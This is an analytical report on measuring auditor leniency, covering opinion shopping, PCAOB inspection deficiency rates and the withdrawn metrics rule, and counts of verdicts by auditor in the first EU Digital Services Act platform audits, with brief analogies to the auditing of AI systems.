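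A partner's record can also go out of date. *The Impact of Client Bankruptcies on Auditors’ Judgment and Future Audit Engagements* (Ivanova, Tylaite and Zhu, 2025) found that Swedish auditors gave more going-concern warnings to distressed clients after going through a client's bankruptcy. The change was greater among auditors who had been sanctioned. This is consistent with the earlier study, because a lenient partner can become stricter and still be more lenient than colleagues. But a missed bankruptcy on a partner's record may have made that partner more careful. According to a European Accounting Association summary, the study found no evidence that these auditors' earlier work had generally been inadequate.

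### Estimating the opinion a company avoided

If some auditors are more lenient than others, companies have an incentive to seek out the lenient ones. Several US studies between 1982 and 1998 looked for this practice, known as opinion shopping, by comparing the last opinion before a change of auditor with the first one after it. They found no general improvement, which suggested that companies either weren't shopping for opinions or weren't succeeding.

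Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, objected that comparing a company's audit opinions before and after it switches auditors is the wrong comparison. Suppose a struggling company received a warning last year. This year, there is an 80% chance that its present auditor would repeat the warning and a 60% chance that a new auditor would give one. If the company switches, it will probably still get a warning, so a before-and-after comparison is likely to show no gain, even though the switch cut its risk by 20 percentage points.

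The right comparison is with the opinion that the company would have received if it had made the opposite choice. Nobody can observe that opinion, so Lennox estimates it. In the US version of the method, the steps are:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts unfavourable opinions from the company's finances, its previous opinion, and whether it has changed auditor. The model allows new and existing auditors to react differently to the same facts.
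2. Use the model to give every company two probabilities of an unfavourable opinion, one if it keeps its auditor and one if it switches.
3. Test whether companies are more likely to dismiss their auditor when switching would lower the probability, after adjusting for other reasons to switch.

The method includes companies that kept their auditors, which the earlier studies had left out. This matters because a company can also shop for a favorable opinion by staying with a lenient auditor when a new one would probably be harsher.

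In UK data from 1988 to 1994, Lennox found that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to change auditors. The US results were similar. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the 828 auditor dismissals in the US sample. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because the companies waited until they could better predict their auditor's opinion. Boards' audit committees, which oversee the auditor, were less likely to approve of these dismissals, and independent members were more likely to leave a committee that disapproved.

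On these figures, only about seven companies in a thousand dismissed their auditor each year to shop for a better opinion. The count leaves out companies that got the opinion they wanted by threatening to switch auditors. It also depends on the model, which could misclassify a recovery as opinion shopping if a company's new managers were both changing the auditor and fixing its finances.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then gave independent audit committees responsibility for choosing auditors. Choi and colleagues applied Lennox's method to 30,333 annual observations of US companies from 2004 onwards and found that some companies still switched auditors to get a better opinion. These companies later had to correct their accounts more often than others, and they paid their new auditors higher fees. Choi and colleagues conclude that the companies were looking for a less independent auditor.

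A kinder interpretation is that some companies leave because their auditor is too harsh. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found that US companies also avoid warnings by moving to another office of the same firm. According to *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, the companies that succeeded tended to choose offices that gave few needless warnings. A lenient office would also give few of them, so this is weak evidence that the old offices were too harsh. Better evidence is that these companies reported higher-quality earnings than companies that didn't shop.

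Researchers also disagree about whether companies can shop for an individual partner. Chen, Peng and colleagues, in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, found that Chinese companies did so by influencing the audit firm's choice of partner. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms but not by changing partners.

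### Who used the figures?

It was mostly academics who turned published audit opinions into measures of leniency. Lennox had to read annual filings by hand to classify the unusual opinions, then combine them with data on defaults and auditor changes. An investor could copy the method, but it would probably be slow. In a summary from the American Accounting Association, Choi suggests that regulators and "sophisticated investors" could use his team's statistical model to identify companies that had shopped for an opinion. Research on individual partners was harder still in the US, where audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each public company's audit only since 2017.

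Companies don't seem to give much weight to missed bankruptcies when they choose auditors. Berglund (2020), in *Do Client Bankruptcies Preceded by Clean Audit Opinions Damage Auditor Reputation?*, studied local audit offices in which a client had gone bankrupt without a warning from the auditor. Berglund found no evidence that these offices lost more clients, earned lower fees or won less new business. Investors marked down the offices' other clients slightly, but only during the financial crisis of 2008 to 2010 and for a month or less.

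Clients of the offices that missed bankruptcies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later, so these misses were a useful sign of poor auditing that anyone could have looked up. The audit committees that choose auditors appear to have ignored it. The Swedish lenders, who had their own money at risk, are the main counterexample.

Companies did respond to another public verdict, the auditor's opinion on internal controls, but they penalised strictness. Auditors of larger US companies give this opinion on the procedures meant to keep errors out of the accounts. The opinion is adverse if the auditor finds a serious gap, called a material weakness. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, found that for each additional adverse opinion an audit office gave, its growth in clients over the next year was 2.2% lower and its growth in fees 6.1% lower.

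Those figures leave out clients that received an adverse opinion and then left the office, so the loss came from companies that hadn't received one. Companies leaving an office that gave many adverse opinions also tended to move to one that gave few. The slowdown in growth lasted two years and was greater when the client that received the adverse opinion was large or the weakness was severe.

The share of adverse opinions on internal controls fell from 15.88% after the requirement began to 4.87% in 2018. Companies may have improved their controls, which was the purpose of the law. Cowle and Rowe suggest that the share may also have fallen because companies avoided strict auditors.

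## What happened when regulators published inspection reports on audit firms?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of US listed companies, re-examines a sample of each firm's audits and publishes the number in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. This gets closer to showing whether the evidence justified an auditor's opinions, which a count of those opinions can't show.

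Research suggests that being open to inspection made auditors more careful. There is less evidence that publishing the results did, because clients seem to have ignored them in the early years. The published rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. That became disputed in 2026, after the rate for the four biggest firms fell from 20% to 8% in one year.

### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the inspectors choose which audits and which parts of them to review, and the firm can't influence the choice. They read the audit team's working papers and interview its members. If they think they have found a problem, they discuss it with the firm. If the firm's explanation doesn't satisfy them, they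 send a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing before the PCAOB decides whether to report the matter.

The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report, which lists audits where the PCAOB believes the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. Part I.B covers other breaches of auditing standards, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of independence rules. The deficiency rate that firms and journalists quote is the share of inspected audits listed in Part I.A.

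A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see only the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the auditors of US public companies, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025, apparently those of the six largest firms, led a company to correct its accounts. In AI auditing, an inspector might similarly find that Pellworth, the invented auditor of medical chatbots, had run too few tests to justify rating a flaw "medium", though the rating could still be right.

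### What stays secret

Part I of the report is public from the start, but it omits the clients' names. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), for example, the client in the first deficient audit is called "Issuer A", an industrial company. So an investor in one of KPMG's clients can't look up whether that client's audit was deficient.

Part II covers weaknesses in how the firm controls the quality of its work, including how it pays and promotes partners, accepts clients and checks its own audits. By law, the PCAOB must keep these criticisms secret if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the weaknesses, but outsiders never learn about the ones it fixes.

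The public learns about unpublished criticisms late. According to slides that PCAOB staff prepared in 2026, the PCAOB has taken between four months and three years after the 12-month deadline to decide whether a firm has done enough to address them. KPMG's report is dated 21 May 2026 and mostly concerns audits of 2024 accounts. If it contains an unpublished criticism that KPMG fails to address, the public might not find out until 2030. On 1 September 2026, the PCAOB published previously secret portions of two reports because the problems had not been fixed.

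### Why a deficiency rate isn't a firm's average

The inspectors deliberately look for audits that are likely to have problems. Of the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed in 2025, they chose 48 because of risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies emerging topics chose the other four. All eight deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk, so the deficiency rate was 17% in that group and 0% in the random group. But with only 12 random audits, the true rate across all of KPMG's audits could plausibly be as high as 26%.

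From 2023 to 2025, 22% of KPMG's risk-selected audits were deficient, compared with 11% of the others. In 2023, though, the two rates were almost identical.

A firm's published deficiency rate can change when inspectors change how they select audits, even if the firm's work stays the same. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky. If 20% of the risky audits and 4% of the rest are deficient, the firm's true rate is 5.6%. An inspector who picks 48 risky audits and 12 at random from all 1,000 would expect to publish a rate of about 17%. With 30 risky audits and 30 picked at random, the expected rate would be about 13%.

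The inspectors also review only parts of each audit, usually the hardest parts, and can miss deficiencies elsewhere. The PCAOB cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable between firms or over time. In describing its procedures, it adds that a report isn't meant to be a "balanced report card". Journalists and the firms compare the rates anyway, probably because they have little else to compare.

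### Deficiency rates since 2020

The combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). The rate rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

In *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, Flook (2026) reports that the 2025 deficiency rates for the six largest firms were 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC, 13% for KPMG, 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO. The gap between the Big Four and the other two is too large to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect differences in their clients. The order within the Big Four means little, because even the difference between Deloitte, with three deficient audits out of 64, and KPMG, with eight, could easily be due to chance.

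Some of the changes from year to year were large. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that EY had 18 deficient audits out of 64 in 2024 and 3 out of 64 in 2025. BDO had 18 out of 30 (60%) in 2024.

The following figures from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, cover 780 audits by 143 firms in 2025.

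| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

Most small firms face inspection only once every three years, so the 2024 and 2025 figures for them largely describe different firms.

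In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) also publishes reports on the largest firms, but it grades each audit on four levels: good, limited improvements required, improvements required, and significant improvements required. The share of the largest firms' audits in the bottom two grades fell from about a third in 2019/20 to under a quarter in 2022/23. Over roughly the same years, the US rate for the Big Four more than doubled. Separate national firms from the same international networks did the audits in both countries. The inspectors used different scales and chose different audits, so these figures don't show that British auditors got better while American ones got worse.

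### Better audits or softer inspectors?

A deficiency rate is a kind of verdict distribution, because it records how often inspectors failed the audits they examined. Like an auditor's pass rate, it can improve because the work got better or because the people judging the work became more lenient.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests the second explanation for 2025. If the Big Four's earlier trend had continued, their rate would have been between 14% and 17%, not 8%. The post estimates a one in 14,000 probability that chance alone produced the improvement. That calculation assumes the two years' samples are comparable, which the PCAOB doesn't guarantee, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

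In the meantime, the SEC had removed four of the five board members of the PCAOB, which it oversees, and cut the board's pay, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Enforcement had already slowed. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 cases over audit work before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year under an acting chair, George Botic, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

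The dates on the reports also look odd. The previous year, all the Big Four's reports had the same date. This time, Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. According to the blog post, a successful challenge by one or more firms could explain both the delay and the low rates, but this is speculation because the law keeps the whole process confidential.

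Some evidence suggests that more lenient inspections didn't cause the fall in rates. In 2025, before the new chair arrived in February 2026, Botic told Thomson Reuters that the inspectors expected the largest firms' rates to fall again. The staff's slides show that they normally inspect these firms between April and August, so most of the inspection work probably took place under the old board. Rates also fell sharply at smaller US firms, which have much less political influence than the Big Four. This evidence doesn't rule out greater leniency, since Botic didn't predict a fall to 8% and the new board still had to approve the reports.

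Inspectors in other countries did not see a similar improvement. According to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, a worldwide survey of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024. In October 2026, PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis said the organisation was still trying to identify the cause of the US results.

The published reports can't settle the matter. Someone would have to compare the draft findings with the final ones or have a second team re-inspect some of the same audits. The blog post suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors for the drafts, which the firms are free to share.

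### The effect of inspection and the effect of publication

Evidence that inspections improve audits doesn't prove that publishing the results helps. Auditors may take more care simply because an inspector might review their work, or because they could be fined or criticized privately.

Before the PCAOB existed, accounting firms reviewed one another under a scheme run by their own profession. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that firms gained clients after a clean peer review and lost them after a bad one. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found no such response to the PCAOB's published reports, which clients didn't appear to regard as a useful signal of quality.

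This is surprising, because an independent inspector should be more credible than a fellow accountant. One likely reason is that a peer review gave an overall opinion on the firm, while the PCAOB gives none and keeps its criticisms of quality control secret. A client reading that a firm had three deficient audits would have had to judge whether that was a lot. The study covers the early years of inspection. Comparison has become easier in recent years because the samples are larger and the reports come out at the same time.

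Small auditors reacted more strongly to the 2002 reforms. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market afterwards. Those that left were of lower quality than those that stayed, judging by their peer reviews, inspection reports and compliance with the rules. Their former clients were then more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor, which suggests that the old auditors had been lenient. DeFond and Lennox attribute the improvement in audit quality to inspections driving out poor auditors. But an auditor could leave to avoid being inspected at all, so this effect didn't depend on anyone reading a published report.

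The best evidence on inspection comes from foreign auditors. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those whose clients had shares listed in the US. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. More warnings could partly mean more false alarms, but the other two results also point to stricter auditing. The comparison can't completely separate the effect of inspection from that of publication, because auditors open to inspection also had to expect a public report.

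*Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that after the PCAOB published inspection reports on foreign auditors, their market share at home rose by about 4% to 6% relative to competitors it didn't inspect. Clients seem to have valued the foreign regulator's oversight. This is encouraging for an AI auditor that volunteers for inspection, but the clients were responding to supervision, which a table of past verdicts would not provide.

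The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret unless the firm fails to fix the problems within a year, so their release allows a more direct test of publication. In *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, Nagy (2014) found that audit firms lost market share after these criticisms were released. Clients can therefore respond to a published criticism when it is plainly bad and concerns the whole firm. But a firm that fails to fix its problems within a year probably has other troubles that drive clients away, and most of the firms whose criticisms were released were small.

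Lawyers also read the reports. When the PCAOB considered requiring further disclosures in 2024, it cited research showing that auditors with published deficiencies later faced more lawsuits. The risk of being sued gives firms another reason to avoid deficiencies, but an equally strong reason to contest the findings.

### The attempt to make firms publish statistics about themselves

In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have made audit firms publish standard figures about their own work. It would have applied to any firm that audited at least one of the larger listed companies that the SEC calls accelerated filers. PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) sets out eight areas:

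- the hours worked by partners and managers compared with junior staff
- the weekly workload of senior staff
- training hours
- years of experience in auditing
- years of experience in the client's industry
- staff turnover
- the share of the work done before and after the client's year-end
- the corrections that clients had made to accounts the firm had audited in the past three years.

Firms would have reported most of these figures for the firm as a whole and for each large client's audit. They could have included up to 1,000 characters of explanation.

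Only the last item measures how audits turned out. The others describe the people and time that went into them, and the PCAOB conceded that some of the most important qualities of a good audit, such as scepticism, can't be measured directly. This is partly why it avoided the older name "audit quality indicators". None of the figures would have shown how often a firm gave warnings or adverse opinions, so an investor couldn't have used them to calculate a verdict distribution.

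The PCAOB's original proposal, from April 2024, covered 11 areas. The PCAOB dropped four after objections and added training hours. Two of the dropped areas were firms' monitoring of their own audits and the link between partners' quality ratings and their pay. Outsiders would probably have learned more about leniency from these than from hours and experience, because they concern what a firm does when it finds that a partner has done poor work.

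The PCAOB mainly argued that voluntary disclosure hadn't worked. Many of the largest firms already published some of these figures, but each used its own definitions and could change or stop its reporting at any time. Investors' groups had asked for comparable data for years. In 2008, a Treasury advisory committee had recommended that the PCAOB study whether it was feasible to publish indicators of audit quality, and the PCAOB had consulted on the idea in 2015.

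Audit firms opposed the rule. In a letter to the SEC, the Center for Audit Quality (2025) argued that readers would misinterpret the figures and that firms would have to spend heavily on explaining them. It added that figures about a single audit might breach the client's confidentiality and that lawyers would use them in lawsuits. The PCAOB agreed that lawyers would use the figures but thought the risk of being sued would encourage better audits. The Center also complained that the PCAOB had rushed, taking 226 days from proposal to adoption, about half its recent average.

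The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, warned that the rule could push small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025). That is a drawback if it leaves companies with fewer auditors to choose from. But the auditors that left the public company market after 2002 were generally the worse ones.

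The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone would use the figures. The Center for Audit Quality had surveyed 250 audit committee members, of whom 59% said their present information met all their needs and 36% said it met most of them. The PCAOB pointed out that 27% wanted more information. The survey is weak evidence about whether other people would use the figures, because committee members can ask their auditor for information, while ordinary investors and most people who rely on an AI audit can't.

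The PCAOB had better evidence from an earlier disclosure. Firms had made similar objections to naming the partner in charge of each audit, yet in 2023 people searched the PCAOB's database of those names more than 333,000 times. The searches show that people were curious, but not that the names changed their decisions. One investment analyst who wrote to the PCAOB expected index fund managers to ignore the new figures and busy analysts to have little reason to study them.

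The rule never took effect. The PCAOB adopted it two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and it still needed the SEC's approval. According to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025), the PCAOB withdrew the rule on 11 February 2025, a month before the deadline for a decision. The PCAOB told reporters that it would keep working on a version that the SEC's new leadership could approve. *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* (Ho, 2025) quotes Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the board, who thought the project was "almost certainly dead". Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, complained that the audit firms had beaten investors once again.

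Sixteen years of discussion therefore produced no data on whether such figures help anyone. The firms that would bear the costs were few and well organised, while the investors who might benefit had many other concerns. Timing partly explains the politics, but this pattern of support is likely to recur with AI auditors.

### Plans to change the inspections

Logothetis has made reform of the inspections his first priority. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he said inspectors should draw on each firm's assessment of which clients are risky. This could direct inspectors to problems sooner, and he said it might lead them to inspect more audits. But it could also give a firm some influence over which of its audits are inspected, unless inspectors keep choosing others independently.

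In June the PCAOB chair argued that "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. He wants inspectors to focus more on how a firm controls quality. The law keeps criticisms of those controls secret at first, so the public might see a smaller share of what inspectors learn.

The PCAOB's staff presented more detailed ideas to an advisory council in the summer. As PCAOB (2026) stressed when it posted the slides in August, the board has not approved them. The staff would replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a single scale of severity:

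| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Audit failure / not independent | The firm needs to do more work to support its opinion, or may not be objective |
| Improvement required | There was a significant breach, but it probably didn't affect the opinion |
| No or limited improvement required | There was no breach, or only a minor one |

The reports would leave out minor findings. Audit committee members have asked for something like a severity scale because the present reports don't distinguish clearly enough between serious and less serious findings, according to Corporate Board Member's *Audit Committee Members Weigh In On PCAOB Strategic Priorities*.

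A new scale would also make deficiency rates from before and after the change hard to compare. Some findings that now go into Part I.A would become "improvement required", so the share of audits with the worst grade could fall even if the audits stayed the same. US brokers' switch to new rating scales in 2002 caused the same problem. Inspectors could avoid it by grading one year's audits on both scales.

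The staff also suggested inspecting fewer audits at firms that appear to be low-risk. Among the firms inspected every year, a low-risk one would have 10 to 25 ordinary reviews and a high-risk one 25 to 60, plus some extra reviews aimed at particular risks. This would be a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it would make the safest-looking firms the hardest to judge. If inspectors found no deficiencies in ten randomly chosen audits, the firm's true deficiency rate could still plausibly be as high as 31%. If they found none in 60, it could be as high as about 6%.

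Based on the mock-up, the new report would show how often each firm's clients had corrected their accounts. An earlier version also included statistics on each firm's audit practice, but the staff removed them.

In March 2026, Canada's audit regulator published inspection reports on individual firms for the first time, according to Accounting Today.

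## What do the published audits of large online platforms show?

Since late 2024, the largest online platforms in the EU have had to publish a yearly audit report with a separate verdict on each of their legal duties. Anyone can use these reports to count how often each auditor passed its clients, as the proposed disclosure rule would allow for AI auditors. The first year's totals differ widely between audit firms, but the firm that critics consider the strictest doesn't stand out. The totals also depend heavily on what counts as one verdict and on how to count cases where the auditor declined to give one.

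### How the audits work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these services to hire and pay an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the service meets dozens of duties, such as acting on reports of illegal content, labelling adverts, explaining the recommender systems that choose what users see, and assessing "systemic risks" such as harm to children.

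*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that a platform can pick any qualified firm as its auditor, within three limits. The firm can't have sold the platform other services in the past year, its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't stay for more than ten consecutive years.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines three verdicts:

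- "Positive" means that the platform has complied with the duty.
- "Positive with comments" means that it has complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the platform set itself.
- "Negative" means that it has not complied.

The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if the opinion on any duty is negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion must explain why. Auditors call this outcome a disclaimer of opinion, though the regulation doesn't list it as a fourth verdict. The platform then has a month to say how it will act on the recommendations. It may reject them if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

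ChatGPT will soon go through this process. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Under the Commission's timetable for new services, the first audit should be finished by about the end of 2027.

### Counting platforms or counting duties

The accounting firm KPMG, itself one of the auditors, has counted the verdicts in two rounds of reports and compares them in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

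| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts on single duties** | | |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| **Overall opinions on platforms** | | |
| Negative | 16 of 19 | 19 of 23 |
| Positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |

The share of negative verdicts on single duties almost halved, yet more than 80% of platforms still failed overall. This can happen because more results mean more chances to fail, as with the tallies of New York City's bias audits. In the first round, the average platform had about 70 duties. If each duty had an independent 6% chance of a negative verdict, only about one platform in 75 would have none. The chance would have to fall to about 1% for half of the platforms to have none.

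The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to compare auditors. It has the opposite problem to US accounting opinions, where almost every company passes. A platform with one breach also gets the same opinion as a platform with twenty.

If each duty counts as one verdict, easy duties push up the pass rate. In the second round of audits, every platform complied with the duty to give authorities a point of contact. That verdict counts as much toward the pass rate as the verdict on whether a platform has properly assessed its risks to children.

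It is more useful to follow one duty at a time. These are some of the larger changes in KPMG's figures.

| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to challenge the decision | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from trusted flaggers (approved expert organisations) | 0% | 23% |
| Tell users the outcome of their complaints | 15% | 24% |
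| Handle reports of illegal content diligently | 36% | 14% |
| Give reasons for restricting content | 26% | 5% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Offer a feed that isn't based on profiling | 22% | 0% |

Platforms did much worse on some duties than on average. But with about 20 platforms per duty, a single verdict moves a duty's rate by about five percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little.

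### The distribution for each auditor

KPMG's study breaks the verdicts down by platform and by duty, but not by auditor. For the first round, Zornetta gives the counts for each platform and names its auditor.

Zornetta's table and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) agree on the share of negative verdicts if "partly compliant" counts as negative. Of the 1,195 verdicts that auditors reached in Zornetta's table, 39 (3%) are "not compliant" and 93 are "partly compliant". Together they make 132, or 11%, which is the share KPMG reports as negative. Counted this way, every platform in Zornetta's table except Wikipedia has at least one negative verdict, and KPMG also found negatives in every report except Wikipedia's.

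The label an auditor gives a verdict affects how compliant a platform appears. Zornetta's table lists five "partly compliant" verdicts for Facebook and no "not compliant" ones. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* reported that Meta, which owns Facebook, had five areas needing adjustment and no complete non-compliance. Those five areas would have counted as negatives in KPMG's study.

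The table below gives the first-round distributions with the two categories combined. The last column leaves out the duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

| Auditor | Platforms | Compliant | Partly or not compliant | No conclusion | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 583 | 37 | 28 | 6% |
| Deloitte | 4 | 169 | 44 | 55 | 21% |
| KPMG | 3 | 162 | 42 | 25 | 21% |
| FTI Consulting | 1 | 72 | 9 | 2 | 11% |
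| Holistic AI | 1 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **19** | **1,063** | **132** | **110** | **11%** |

EY gave negative verdicts less than a third as often as Deloitte or KPMG. Negative verdicts made up less than 10% of the total for each of the ten platforms EY audited, but for only one of the seven that Deloitte and KPMG audited. Several of these platforms have the same owner, so comparing companies is fairer. EY audited five companies, and Deloitte and KPMG audited six between them. If auditors had been assigned to these eleven companies at random, EY would have had rates this low about once in 230 times.

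The type of platform doesn't explain the gap between EY and other auditors. KPMG found that social media platforms generally did worse than marketplaces and search engines, but five of EY's ten platforms were social media, and EY's negative share on those was only 6%. Other auditors' negative shares were 11% for X, 17% for TikTok and 29% for LinkedIn.

This is a good reason to look more closely at EY, but it doesn't prove that EY was lenient. EY's clients included Apple, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet, which may have spent more on compliance. One client can also dominate the figures of an auditor with few clients. Booking.com accounted for 17 of Deloitte's 44 negative verdicts and 30 of the 55 duties on which Deloitte reached no conclusion.

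FTI's figure is the most surprising, because its share of negative verdicts was about half that of Deloitte or KPMG, even though researchers who have read the reports regard its audit of X as the toughest of the first round. That audit stood out because of which duties it failed X on, and a table of totals doesn't show that.

### Verdicts that auditors withheld

Auditors reached no conclusion on 110 of the 1,305 duties they examined in the first round, or about 8%. In 53 cases this was because the Commission was already investigating the platform over the same duty. In the other 57 the auditors lacked evidence for some other reason.

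Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, objects strongly to the first group. EY skipped 14 duties in its audit of Facebook, including the main duties on systemic risk. EY argued that it couldn't be sure of any conclusion because the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows this. A platform may redact sensitive passages before publication, but that doesn't excuse the auditor from doing the work. EY couldn't blame Facebook either, since EY's own report said that the company had cooperated fully.

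The practice came from guidance by the European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. Albert writes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the unstated reason is fear of liability, because the Commission might later contradict an auditor's clear opinion. The Commission has not formally addressed the practice.

Withheld verdicts can change a platform's record a lot. EY gave Facebook negative verdicts on five of the 52 duties it judged, or 10%. If the 14 duties it skipped had all been negative, the figure would have been 29%. The true figure is probably in between, but an open investigation makes a breach more likely than usual. By withholding verdicts, an auditor can therefore avoid giving its most probable negatives without passing a platform on any duty it should fail.

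A disclaimer can also be a sign that the auditor is strict. Deloitte reached no conclusion on some of LinkedIn's transparency duties because LinkedIn hadn't documented the systems behind its figures. A more lenient auditor might have accepted the figures.

Audit firms also differed in how they handled duties they could not test. One duty concerned the independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms, but the Commission had not yet published its list of those bodies. Deloitte gave Zalando a disclaimer on this duty, while other auditors treated similar duties as out of scope or gave a positive verdict because the platform had prepared as far as it could. The same situation could therefore count against a platform, in its favour or not at all, depending on the auditor.

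This happened again in the second round with the duties to give researchers access to data. The detailed rules came into force only after the audit period, and no researcher had made a request under them. About half the platforms marked most of these duties as not applicable. Auditors gave the others mostly positive opinions on procedures that nobody had used yet.

### X replaces its auditor

Albert reviewed the opinions on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, in all 19 first-round reports. Most opinions were positive, with or without comments. Four platforms received disclaimers, and only X received negative opinions. The Commission had opened an investigation in December 2023 that covered X's handling of systemic risks, but FTI, X's first auditor, still gave verdicts on those duties.

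FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said that it had assessed the data risks separately but didn't provide that assessment. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard and not also considering the risks of leaving the posts up.

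X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

FTI had given X nine negatives, but according to KPMG, BDO gave it none, only positives and positives with comments. Elsewhere in the same study, KPMG contradicts this by calling Snapchat and Stripchat the only platforms without negatives. But its chart of all 23 platforms appears to show three without any, which fits its statement about X.

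BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. This is odd because the Commission's regulation requires at least one negative verdict on a single duty for an overall negative. In the same circumstances, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Someone who counted only the verdicts on single duties would conclude that X had fixed its problems, while someone who counted only overall opinions would see no change.

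Albert suggests that X chose BDO because it could expect BDO to withhold its opinion. That is plausible, since BDO belonged to the group that had issued the guidance. It would be a form of opinion shopping in which the client gets no opinion instead of a negative one. But the switch doesn't prove X's motive, because the DSA lets platforms change auditors and some other EU audit rules require periodic changes.

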